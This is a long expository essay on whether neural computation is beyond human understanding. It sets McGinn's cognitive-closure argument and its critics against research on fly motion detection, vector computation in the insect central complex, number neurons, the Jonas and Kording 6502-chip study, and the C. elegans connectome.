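The philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), and others have since used his definition. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property, and closed to a theory if and only if they cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. Closure is usually relative to a type of mind. In McGinn's example, armadillos cannot solve problems in elementary arithmetic, but people can. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it, as electrons are real though monkeys presumably cannot conceive of them.

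McGinn argued that people are closed to the property of the brain that makes it conscious. He was sure such a property exists because he didn't believe in miracles. He saw two ways people might look for it.

Through introspection, people learn what pain feels like but not how it depends on their brains, and McGinn thought no amount of careful attention would change that. They could also examine the brain, but the senses present things laid out in space, and he couldn't imagine anything in that space that would explain why a brain has experiences.

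McGinn thought that scientists could not infer the property that explains consciousness, even though they often infer things they cannot see. People arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of objects they could see, and they accepted it because it explained what they observed. In his view, what they observe in a brain is physical, and physical causes are enough to explain it, so they would never need to infer the property and would never arrive at it.

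McGinn wrote that the problem of consciousness is beyond us because of its type, not its size. He suspected that the correct theory is quite simple, and that bigger brains wouldn't help our descendants find it if they still formed their concepts by perception and introspection.

### Does the argument reach computation?

McGinn's argument fails for the ant, because everything that needs explaining is physical. The ant walks, cells in its brain become more or less active, and it turns towards its nest. McGinn says that everything physical has a purely physical explanation, and by that principle people can infer from observation whatever explains the turn. He also allows that people can understand complicated movements and have some ability to deal with theories of language.

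People also have the concepts needed for a theory of the ant's addition, such as adding, storing a total and comparing one direction with another. They have had these concepts for centuries and have built machines that carry out each operation. Scientists still need to find out which physical changes stand for which numbers and how the cells combine them, but they can already propose answers and test them. McGinn could claim that consciousness is different because nobody can say what kind of thing the missing idea would be.

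This doesn't guarantee that people have every concept they will need. A brain or a large trained network might reach a correct sum using concepts that people can't form, and that computation would then be closed to human minds in McGinn's sense. But his argument gives no reason to expect such a case, because it depends on a gap between the physical and the conscious.

Other philosophers doubt that he succeeds even about consciousness. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, finds his main arguments inconclusive and adds that a modular mind, one made up of specialised parts, need not be closed to such questions. That point also bears on Chomsky, who thinks of the mind as a collection of specialised organs.

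### Failure and bafflement

Mysterians often point out how long a question has gone unanswered. McGinn concedes that long failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and the history of chemistry shows that it can mislead. He puts more weight on how deeply the question baffles us, so deeply that we struggle even to say what we want to know.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that people can have a true theory without being able to make intuitive sense of it, and that bafflement is evidence only of this lack of intuitive understanding. The table gives an example of each of the four situations they distinguish.

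| What the thinkers have | Can they make sense of it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A true theory | Yes | People and the cash register |
| No true theory within reach | No, even if someone handed them one | Dogs and electrons |
| A false theory | Yes | Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre |
| A true theory | No | Physicists and quantum superposition |

In quantum superposition, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can make intuitive sense of that, but physicists can write down the equations and accurately predict what particles will do. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence shows at most that people might be in a similar position with consciousness. They don't claim to have shown that humans can understand everything.

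Their criticism weakens the passages where McGinn dwells on how eerie and miraculous consciousness seems. It does less damage to his claim about inference, which is about the concepts people can form, not how they feel about them. But the distinction is useful for neural computation. Suppose a theory of the ant's brain passed the tests of prediction, intervention and rebuilding. If people could follow the theory but still found it bizarre, we would say that it explained the ant's addition.

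### What language and tools add

The comparison with rats ignores what language does for people, which is why Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calls the case for closure a "pseudo-biological argument". Spiders cannot think about fishing and birds cannot think about democracy, but a human brain benefits from the work of many other brains, past and present, because people can tell each other what they have found. Dennett notes that ordinary people now easily understand ideas that the geniuses of their grandparents' generation could not have thought of. In his view, this shifts the burden of proof to those who say that some questions are closed to human minds.

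Dennett also objected that people can at least understand the questions that are supposed to defeat them, whereas rats never even wonder about prime numbers. McGinn's answer was to imagine a mind that can only form ideas by copying what it perceives. It might notice that heating a gas raises its pressure and understand the question of why, but it could never find the answer because it could not form the idea of an atom. Chomsky adds that our minds probably also limit the questions we can ask, so there may be good questions that never occur to us.

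These replies show that understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. Still, understanding a question provides more of the answer in some cases than in others. Someone who asks how a brain adds already knows what adding is and can recognise a mechanism that does it, so Dennett's point is stronger for arithmetic than for consciousness.

Tools further widen the gap between people and other animals. McGinn once compared our mental limits to our inability to fly, and Vlerick replies that we fly in aeroplanes. Mathematics, writing and instruments extend our mental abilities, so that a ten-year-old with a pencil can solve problems that an adult couldn't solve unaided. Vlerick expects McGinn to answer that tools only add power, while we lack the right kind of thought. But tools can change the kind of thought too. The philosopher Immanuel Kant believed that people could only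 conceive of space and time as absolute, yet Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently. Vlerick concludes that proving closure requires showing that no possible tool could overcome it.

Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody knows what tools people will invent. Tools are also easy to overestimate, because they extend understanding only when they help their users follow the reasons for an answer. If an experimenter put a lamp at every prime-numbered junction, a rat could run the maze perfectly by turning right at the lamps, without learning anything about primes. Similarly, someone who uses a computer to predict a network's output may understand the network no better than before.

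### Following every step

The physicist David Deutsch believes that people can understand anything that anyone could explain. According to Chomsky, Deutsch holds that progress became potentially "unbounded" once scientists learned to search for the best explanations. Chomsky replies that something infinite can still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones.

That is a good reply to the claim about endless progress, but Deutsch also has an argument from the theory of computing. A computer is universal if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, so the comparison with English and its lack of Greek sentences doesn't apply to it. A person with pencil and paper is universal too, because every computation breaks down into steps as simple as reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol. If a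 cleverer creature understood a theory that people find impossible, and its understanding consisted of computations in its brain, a person could in principle work through the same computations. Deutsch concludes that no explanation is closed to us, though some may take us a very long time.

The usual reply is that someone can follow every step of a computation without understanding the whole. One example is an old method of multiplication. To multiply 13 by 24, a person writes the numbers side by side. On each new row, they halve the left number, ignoring remainders, and double the right one, until the left number is 1. They then cross out every row with an even number on the left and add up the remaining numbers on the right.

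| Left | Right | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | Yes |
| 6 | 48 | No |
| 3 | 96 | Yes |
| 1 | 192 | Yes |

The total is 24 + 96 + 192 = 312, which is correct. Anyone who can halve, double and add can use the method on any pair of whole numbers without knowing why it works. It works because 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, and the remaining rows are 1, 4 and 8 times 24. The halving shows which of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on add up to the left-hand number.

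A person who worked through the cleverer creature's computations might be like someone who halves and doubles numbers without knowing why. The computation would contain the creature's understanding, but the person carrying it out would still lack that understanding. Similarly, Vlerick and Boudry say that a mathematician can handle infinity in equations while struggling to grasp what infinite space would be like.

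The example also offers Deutsch some support, because the missing idea took one sentence to state and most readers will have understood it. Perhaps every computation has an explanation like that, or at least a long one made of pieces that people can take in one at a time. If so, people with enough time and help could understand every computation. But universality guarantees only that a person can carry out the steps, not that there is always a way to explain them.

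### Where the limits might lie

Chomsky's argument from biology makes it likely that human understanding has limits. Evolution shaped our brains for surviving and raising children, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they could also form every concept anyone could ever need. Vlerick grants only that limits are possible. Either way, the argument is about minds in general, not neurons, networks or computation, so it is too general to show which questions are beyond us.

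Vlerick sees "no way to pinpoint mysteries", since nobody can point to a true theory and show that humans cannot think it. Chomsky is more hopeful, and thinks experiments on how people form concepts and theories might one day clarify the boundary between problems and mysteries. Until they do, anyone who says that a particular neural computation is permanently unintelligible needs evidence from that computation.

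## Multiplication and vector addition in the fly brain

Since Gallistel made his remark in the 1990s, neuroscientists have worked out how one type of neuron in the fruit fly *Drosophila* multiplies, and how several types together add. Fruit flies suit this work because the same types of neuron recur in every fly, and geneticists can breed flies in which only one type glows or is silenced. Researchers can therefore test a proposed mechanism by interfering with just the cells it involves.

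### Why seeing motion takes multiplication

A light-sensitive cell in a fly's eye registers the brightness of one point. It responds the same way whether a bar passes from the left or from the right, so later neurons have to find the direction by comparing neighbouring points over time. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a method for this in 1956, after studying how walking beetles turn when they see movement. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) explains that the method delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from the next.

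If a spot of light moves from the left point to the right point in exactly the time of the delay, the delayed left signal and the undelayed right signal arrive together, and their product is 1 × 1 = 1. If the spot moves from right to left, the right signal has gone before the delayed left signal arrives, so the products are 0 × 1 and 1 × 0, which are both 0. Adding the signals would not distinguish the two directions, because the total over the crossing is 2 either way.

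For decades nobody knew which neurons did the multiplying, and the likely candidates were too small to record from easily. Genetic tools eventually led researchers to the T4 cells, the first neurons on the route from the eye that respond to a bright edge moving one way but not the other. T5 cells do the same for dark edges. When researchers blocked both types, walking flies stopped turning to follow a moving scene.

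### Multiplying by releasing a brake

A neuron's voltage depends on which channels in its membrane are open. Open excitatory channels pull the voltage up towards some value E, measured from the cell's resting voltage. Leak channels, which are always open, pull it back to rest, and in the simplest case inhibitory channels do the same. The conductance g of a set of channels measures how easily current passes through them, and so how hard they pull. The cell's voltage above rest, V, is then an average of E and zero, weighted by the conductances:

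V = E × g_exc / (g_leak + g_exc + g_inh)

The table gives V when g_leak is 1.

| | Inhibition on (g_inh = 3) | Inhibition off (g_inh = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No excitation (g_exc = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Excitation (g_exc = 0.5) | 0.11E | 0.33E |

Lifting the inhibition alone doesn't change the voltage, because nothing is pulling it away from rest. Excitation alone gives 0.5E/4.5, or 0.11E. Together they give 0.5E/1.5, or 0.33E, which is three times the sum of their separate effects. While the inhibitory channels are open, much of the excitatory current leaks out through them. When they close, the cell's electrical resistance rises, and the same input produces a larger voltage.

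This is only roughly multiplication. A true product is zero whenever either factor is zero, but here the excited cell still reaches 0.11E with the brake on. Doubling the excitation to 1 doesn't double V either, but only raises it from 0.33E to 0.5E.

*A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (Borst, 2018) analyses the more general case, in which inhibition pulls the voltage below rest. In its example, excitatory channels pull the voltage towards +50 millivolts and inhibitory ones towards −10. If each conductance equals the leak conductance when its channels are open, the paper's formulas give a rise of 18.3 millivolts for excitation alone and 5 for lifting the inhibition alone. Both together give 30, which is 6.7 more than the sum. Two excitatory inputs of the same strength give less than their sum, 25 millivolts each but only 33 together. A plain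 membrane can therefore respond to two inputs with more than the sum of its separate responses if one input removes inhibition.

Borst also simulated a grid of 1,600 motion detectors that used this mechanism, along with a second inhibitory input that suppressed responses to motion in the wrong direction. The detectors responded strongly when a pattern drifted one way and hardly at all when it drifted back.

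### Recording from a T4 cell

In *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) looked for this mechanism in living flies. They recorded the voltage of T4 cells, and of five types of neuron that send them signals, while the flies watched moving edges on a screen.

One of the five, called Mi9, is active in the dark and falls silent when light reaches its part of the scene. It releases glutamate, which opens inhibitory chloride channels on the T4 cell. A bright edge moving in the T4 cell's preferred direction silences Mi9 first. About 0.16 seconds later, at the speed used in the experiment, the edge reaches the next facet of the eye and activates two excitatory types, Mi1 and Tm3, whose signals arrive while Mi9's inhibition is lifted. The other two types, Mi4 and C3, inhibit the T4 cell from the far side, so an edge moving the other way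 triggers inhibition first.

If this account is right, the cell's resistance should rise just before its voltage does. Groschner and colleagues found that the resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value when a bright edge moved in the cell's preferred direction. It didn't rise when a bright edge moved in the opposite direction, or for dark edges.

They then interfered with the brake by silencing the T4 cells' gene for GluClα, the channel through which the glutamate acts. They used RNA interference, which destroys a gene's messages before the cell can turn them into protein. The cells' resistance in the dark rose from 5.3 to 6.7 gigaohms, as if the brake were permanently off, and it no longer peaked when an edge passed. The cells also became less selective. Their response to an edge moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction was 90 per cent of the maximum, compared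 with 73 per cent in normal flies. Silencing a different glutamate receptor, which T4 cells barely use, left the figure at 73 per cent.

Silencing the gene in the T4 and T5 cells also affected how the flies walked. On a ball floating on air, the altered flies turned too strongly in response to moving bright edges but responded normally to dark ones. In another test, the flies could steer a dark bar on the screen by walking. Normal flies kept it in front of them, while the altered flies did no better than chance.

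Groschner and colleagues also put the recorded inputs into an extended version of the formula above, and it reproduced the T4 cell's voltage for bright and dark edges in both directions. The rise in resistance and the effects of silencing the gene are more convincing evidence than this match, because they test the mechanism directly. The model was fitted with a strength and a threshold for each input type, and it leaves out about 15 per cent of the cell's inputs.

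The result connects all three of Marr's levels. The cell multiplies to detect direction, and it does this by combining excitation with a release from inhibition. That release depends on a particular chloride channel. Other neurons multiply differently. Groschner and colleagues describe a locust neuron that detects approaching objects by adding logarithms and then undoing the logarithm, as a slide rule does when it turns log 3 + log 4 into 12.

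### A wave that stands for a vector

To keep track of where its nest is, an ant has to add up its movements in different directions. Each movement is a vector, a quantity with a length and a direction. Flies represent vectors in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain.

The region contains a ring of neurons, called EPG cells, that acts as a compass. One stretch of the ring is more active than the rest, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump's position shows which way the fly is facing relative to landmarks such as the sun, although the place on the ring that corresponds to the sun differs from fly to fly.

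*Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* (Ishida, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) explains how other cells turn this heading into a vector. Each cell in a row corresponds to an angle, and activity rises and falls along the row in a smooth wave. The height of the wave gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the direction. If the vector has length A and direction φ, the cell for angle θ has activity A × cos(θ − φ).

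This code is useful because adding two waves cell by cell also adds the vectors they represent. The table shows this for a vector of length 3 at 0 degrees and one of length 4 at 90 degrees.

| Cell's angle | First wave | Second wave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 45° | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 90° | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 135° | −2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 180° | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 225° | −2.1 | −2.8 | −4.9 |
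| 270° | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 315° | 2.1 | −2.8 | −0.7 |

The sums lie on a new wave of height 5 that peaks at about 53 degrees, slightly past the second cell. This is the right answer, because walking 3 metres north and 4 metres east leaves you √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres from the start, about 53 degrees east of north. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, but the cells can still represent negative numbers if a steady background rate raises all their activity by the same amount, which doesn't change the wave's height or the position of its peak.

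Each receiving cell only has to add the two signals that reach it. A wave is a good candidate for the more exotic scheme that Gallistel allowed for. One can read a distance and a direction from it, yet waves are as easy to add as pairs of eastward and northward totals. Some small artificial networks trained to add numbers also use waves.

### How a fly finds its direction of travel

A fly in a side wind may face north while drifting east, and the compass cells in its brain signal only the direction it is facing. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found other cells that signal its direction of travel.

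Tethered flies steered inside a cylinder of lights. A bright dot moved as the fly steered, as a distant sun would, and a field of dimmer dots streamed past as if the fly were travelling forwards, backwards or at an angle. Like the compass neurons, a row of neurons called hΔB cells had a bump of activity. The angle between the two bumps matched the simulated direction of travel relative to the fly's body, so the hΔB bump gave the direction of travel relative to the outside world.

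The hΔB cells get this direction by adding four vectors, each represented by a wave in a separate group of neurons. The waves are tied to the compass, and the wiring shifts them so that they point 45 and 135 degrees to the left and right of the fly's heading. The motion the fly sees sets the height of each wave according to how far the fly is moving in that wave's direction.

Suppose a fly faces 30 degrees east of north and moves directly to its right at a speed of 1. Its forward-right wave points to 30 + 45 = 75 degrees, and its backward-right wave to 30 + 135 = 165 degrees. In an idealised version of the circuit, each of these waves has a height of cos 45°, or 0.71, and the two leftward waves have a height of zero. Adding the four waves gives a wave of height 1 at 120 degrees, which is 90 degrees to the right of the fly's heading.

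Lyu and colleagues measured the heights of the four waves for different directions of travel and added the waves with the expected shifts. The sum closely matched the hΔB bump, even though the calculation had no adjustable numbers. When they blocked the output of the compass cells in walking flies, a related row of cells that receives signals from the hΔB cells still had a bump, but it no longer followed the visual cue. A second group, Lu, Behbahani and Hamburg (2022), reached a similar conclusion at the same time in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*. They identified two of the same cell types and located the conversion in the same part of the central complex.

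### Reversing a vector and steering towards a goal

The circuit needs four groups of cells because the neurons in each group pass on a signal only when excited, so no group can represent a negative length. In a 2023 preprint, Ishida and colleagues found that PFNa neurons, which respond to wind, avoid this limit. The researchers blew puffs of air at walking flies from different directions.

When the air came from in front, the peaks of the PFNa waves lined up with the compass. When it came from behind, the peaks moved to the opposite side, which reverses the vector. This reversal is possible because individual PFNa cells fire ordinary sodium spikes when their voltage rises and slower calcium spikes when it falls far enough. The cells at the bottom of the voltage wave therefore become active, and the wave of activity turns upside down. When the researchers reduced the calcium channel responsible,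 PFNa cells rarely fired calcium spikes in response to air from behind.

Adding a reversed vector is the same as subtracting the original, and subtraction is on Gallistel's list of basic operations. The experiment shows subtraction only for wind direction, so it does not show that an insect can subtract one remembered place from another.

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced how flies use a direction once they have it. A walking fly often picks a direction relative to a bright bar and keeps to it for hundreds of body lengths. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the compass bump moved with it, but a bump in another row of neurons, the FC2 cells, stayed where it was. The flies then turned back to their old direction, as expected if the FC2 bump marked the goal. When the researchers used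 a laser to activate FC2 cells at two places on nearly opposite sides of the fly's map of directions, the flies settled into two headings that differed by 166 degrees on average.

A third type of neuron, the PFL3 cells, compares the goal with the heading. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023) describes how the two sides of the brain compare the compass with two copies of the goal, one shifted left and the other right. Suppose the goal is 60 degrees to the fly's right and each shift is 45 degrees. The left-shifted copy is 15 degrees from the heading, while the right-shifted copy is 105 degrees away. The imbalance between the two sides turns the fly to the right. Once the fly faces its goal, both copies are 45 degrees away and the sides balance. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that flies were worse at keeping to a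 chosen direction when some of their PFL3 cells couldn't send signals, by about as much as the researchers' model predicted.

### Where is the running total?

All of these circuits combine signals that are present at the same time. Path integration also needs a stored total, and nobody has yet found where an insect keeps it.

A leading proposal is a model that Stone and colleagues published in 2017. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) describes it and adds a longer-term memory. In the original model, 16 cells each accumulate the distance travelled in their own direction, and their activity forms a wave that peaks in the direction of home. For an ant 10 metres east and 5 metres north of its nest, the wave would be 11.2 high and peak at 243 degrees. The wave shrinks as the ant walks home and is flat when the ant reaches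 the nest. The simulated animal then starts searching, much as real ants do.

To let the animal return to food, Le Moël and colleagues add a neuron with an inhibitory synapse on the output of each of the 16 cells. When the animal finds food, the strengths of these synapses change to match the current wave. When the animal recalls the site, the neuron subtracts the stored wave from the current one. At the nest, where the current wave is flat, this leaves the stored route home in reverse, which leads to the food. If the animal is at one food site and recalls another, the subtraction gives the difference between their positions, and so a direct route between them.

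The model also suggests an answer to Gallistel's question of how a cell could read a number from a synapse. If the memory neuron fires at the same rate at every recall, its firing serves as the fixed test signal needed to read the synapse. But Le Moël and colleagues describe the added circuitry as hypothetical, and nobody has found such a neuron.

The running total also lacks direct evidence. Goulard and colleagues say there is none for either group of cells that modellers have suggested might hold it. One idea is that neurons hold the total by continually re-exciting one another, but experiments in which researchers knocked insects out with cold make this harder to believe. Afterwards, ants and dung beetles had trouble with the distance home but not the direction, and bumblebees tested over shorter distances showed no effect. If continuing activity were the only store, silencing it should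 have erased both distance and direction.

A detailed map of the region has not settled the question. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) charts the connections among the region's roughly 3,000 neurons. The map suggests which cells could add vectors, but the mapping method could not detect direct electrical links between cells or signalling by small proteins called neuropeptides. A wiring diagram also would not reveal a number stored in molecules inside a cell.

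Recent models still include the memory without explaining it. *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass* (2025), which is mainly on how insects read direction from the sky, represents the memory with an equation that updates a total. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* (2025) adds up the movements directly and says only that path integration "is believed to rely on" circuits in the central complex.

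Experiments on flies have come closer to showing a lasting memory. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies explore a virtual corridor of attractive odour. The flies repeatedly left the corridor and steered back to its edge. They remembered the corridor's direction, and FC2 cells signalled it. The researchers suggest that changeable synapses store this direction, but they haven't shown this. Even if they are right, the flies would be storing only a direction, not a total that grows with every step.

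Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, find strong evidence that ants keep such a total but only weak evidence that flying bees do. In some experiments, bees that had taken a detour signalled the direct direction to the food in their dances, but the distance they signalled was the distance they had flown. A bee that flew 300 metres north and 400 metres east would signal about 700 metres, although the food was only 500 metres away. Egelhaaf and Lindemann suggest that bees instead improve their estimates over repeated trips. This weakens part of Gallistel's case, because some of his best examples come from bees, but the ant's run home remains just as puzzling.

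Gallistel would probably reply that the memory is the hard part, and that the fly experiments haven't found it. The cold experiments give his view some support, because information about direction seems to survive when neural activity is severely disrupted, although changed synapses could explain that as well as molecules could. But his original remark also covered the operations themselves, and that part is out of date for the fly. The explanations needed no strange new ideas, and anyone who knows some trigonometry and how electrical resistance works can follow them.

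### How exact the sums are

The fly's operations are approximate. The T4 cell multiplies only roughly, and the vector circuit matches predictions when averaged over many trials and several flies. An ant's course for home, by contrast, can be accurate to within a degree or two.

A circuit with inaccurate parts could still produce an accurate total. Suppose an ant takes 1,000 steps in a straight line and misjudges the direction of each by 10 degrees, randomly to the left or right. Most of the errors cancel, and its estimate of the overall direction will typically be off by about a third of a degree. If every error went the same way, the estimate would be off by the full 10 degrees. Researchers would need to measure how errors in circuits like the fly's build up over a whole journey to know whether such circuits are good enough for an ant.

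### Seven plus five

People can also add exactly, using symbols. In *The Calculating Brain*, Nieder (2025) reviews research on how brains represent numbers. Monkeys, crows and people all have neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number of items. One such neuron in a person's medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, responded most to three dots. In monkeys, these neurons respond to the number of items whether the items appear together or one after another.

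These cells represent numbers only approximately. A cell that prefers a given number also responds to nearby numbers, and the overlap grows as the numbers get larger. Adults relying on this sense of quantity can barely tell 9 items from 10. The difference between 12 and 13 is proportionally smaller, so they could not reliably use the same sense to determine that 7 + 5 is 12 and not 13. The Pirahã of the Amazon have number words only for "about one", "about two" and "many". In tests of matching quantities, they were accurate for one or two items and increasingly inaccurate from three to ten.

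Another difficulty is that these cells' responses fit a logarithmic scale, on which 1 and 2 are as far apart as 5 and 10. If the brain added the positions of 7 and 5 on that scale, it would get log 7 + log 5 = log 35, which is the position of their product.

Exact arithmetic depends on symbols that people have to learn, and on more than one kind of knowledge. Someone may remember that 7 + 5 is 12, or may work it out by adding 3 to make 10 and then another 2. According to Nieder, researchers can separate these kinds of knowledge in the brain. A scan of Rüdiger Gamm, who performs very large calculations in his head, showed that he used additional areas associated with long-term memory. These findings show where some of the calculation happens and what some of the cells respond to, but nobody has traced from cell to cell how signals for 7 and 5 produce a signal for 12, as researchers have traced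 the fly's direction of travel.

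## Complete data without an explanation: a microchip and a worm

Nobody can yet trace how a person's neurons add 7 and 5, and missing data is an obvious reason. Neuroscientists have no complete map of a human brain's connections, and they can record only a tiny fraction of its neurons at once. If data is all they lack, better instruments will eventually lead to an explanation. Researchers already have complete data for an old computer chip and a wiring diagram for a small worm, so these two cases can show how much such data explains.

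### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were an animal's brain. The 6502 or a nearly identical version ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a switch controlled by an electrical signal. Since all the transistors work in the same known way, the team could simulate the chip exactly, down to the voltage on every wire, and run the original games on the simulation.

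Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds contains a one-bit adder for each binary digit. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

In binary, 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. The rightmost adder receives 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The next receives 1, 0 and the carried 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The third receives 1, 1 and the carried 1, outputs 1 and carries 1, which becomes the leftmost digit. The result is 1100, or 12. Marr's cash register uses the same carrying procedure with different numerals.

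Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each with no player input.

### What each method found

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm to sort the transistors around the registers into types by their connections, much as neuroscientists sort cells. Some groups made sense. One contained transistors that hold a digit in step with the chip's clock, and two others mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't show how the chip adds or follows instructions.

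Neuroscientists also learn what parts of a brain do by seeing what an animal can't do without them. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. But 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

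No transistor is dedicated to a single game. Suppose one is part of an adder that only Donkey Kong uses before showing its first picture. Disabling that transistor would stop Donkey Kong from starting but not the other games, so the transistor would look specific to Donkey Kong although it only helps to add.

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses. None of the five they displayed has a direct role in setting brightness, and the tuning probably arose because different stages of a game look different.

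Brown (2014) had imagined a similar mistake in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In his story, a neurophysiologist pushes an electrode into a computer's arithmetic circuits, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and decides it is a "number representation area". The spot actually carries a single binary digit. Real neurons that respond most strongly to three dots may well represent number, but that response alone can't show what part they play in a sum.

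Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64, most pairs switched almost independently, yet a model that treated all 64 as independent gave badly wrong estimates of how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and taken it as a clue to how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

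When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of nearby transistors, they got rhythms that looked like brain waves, with different frequencies in different parts of the chip, but were by-products of the computation. They then used the averages to test Granger causality, a method that counts one signal as influencing another if the first signal's past helps predict the second's future. The method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where results collect. But during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers, and during Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

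Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many parts as a mixture of a few patterns. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals they knew the chip used. One pattern followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but a researcher who didn't already know about them would have had to guess what the patterns meant, and finding the clock wouldn't have shown them how the chip adds.

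### Where the fault lies

These results look much like published results about brains. Unlike with a brain, anybody can check how much the results for the chip leave out, because people designed it and computer science students learn how it works. Humans can understand the chip, so the methods must be the reason the analysis failed to explain it. If the same methods fail to explain a brain, that is no evidence that the brain is beyond human understanding.

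The chip doesn't show that brains can be understood either. Its designers had to understand it to build it, so they divided it into parts with simple, separate functions. Brains evolved without anyone needing to understand them, and they may not divide into such parts.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are more varied than transistors and have far more inputs, and brains do much more in parallel. But Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods developed for brains to work better on brains than on the chip, since many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of part and no randomness, and experimenters can measure or change anything in it.

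A better defense of neuroscience is that the experiments were crude, because a game that is starting up uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Disabling part of an adder would then have produced particular errors, such as a sum with a missing carry. They also say that a theory would have helped, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

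Researchers studying the fly's eye had such a theory. Thanks to Hassenstein and Reichardt, those who recorded from T4 cells already knew to look for a multiplication. This suggests that complete data is most useful to people who already have a good guess.

### The worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, less than a tenth of the number of transistors in the chip, and researchers can recognise the same neurons in every worm. They have had most of its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, since 1986. Yet Haspel, Baker and colleagues wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that nobody could yet simulate the worm's whole nervous system.

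The chip's wiring was enough for a perfect simulation because engineers know how a transistor responds to its inputs. A neuron's response is much harder to infer from a picture of its connections, which often doesn't show how strong a connection is, how quickly it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the worm neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but excites it overall by releasing others. Connections also change with experience and with the animal's state.

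In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured what the connections do. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

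In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The true figure is probably higher, because many pairs passed neither the test for a functional connection nor the test for the absence of one. But a large fraction of the pairs directly connected in the diagram passed the test for having no functional connection.

Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the wiring diagram, with estimates of which connections excite and which inhibit, and compared its predictions with their measurements. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall fit was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulation scored below zero, so it did worse than predicting the same average response for every pair. The fit was still poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to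 match the data as closely as possible.

This is partly because some signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that have the right receptors. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak connections, but when the researchers activated it, several neurons responded even though the simulation had predicted they wouldn't. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely this way.

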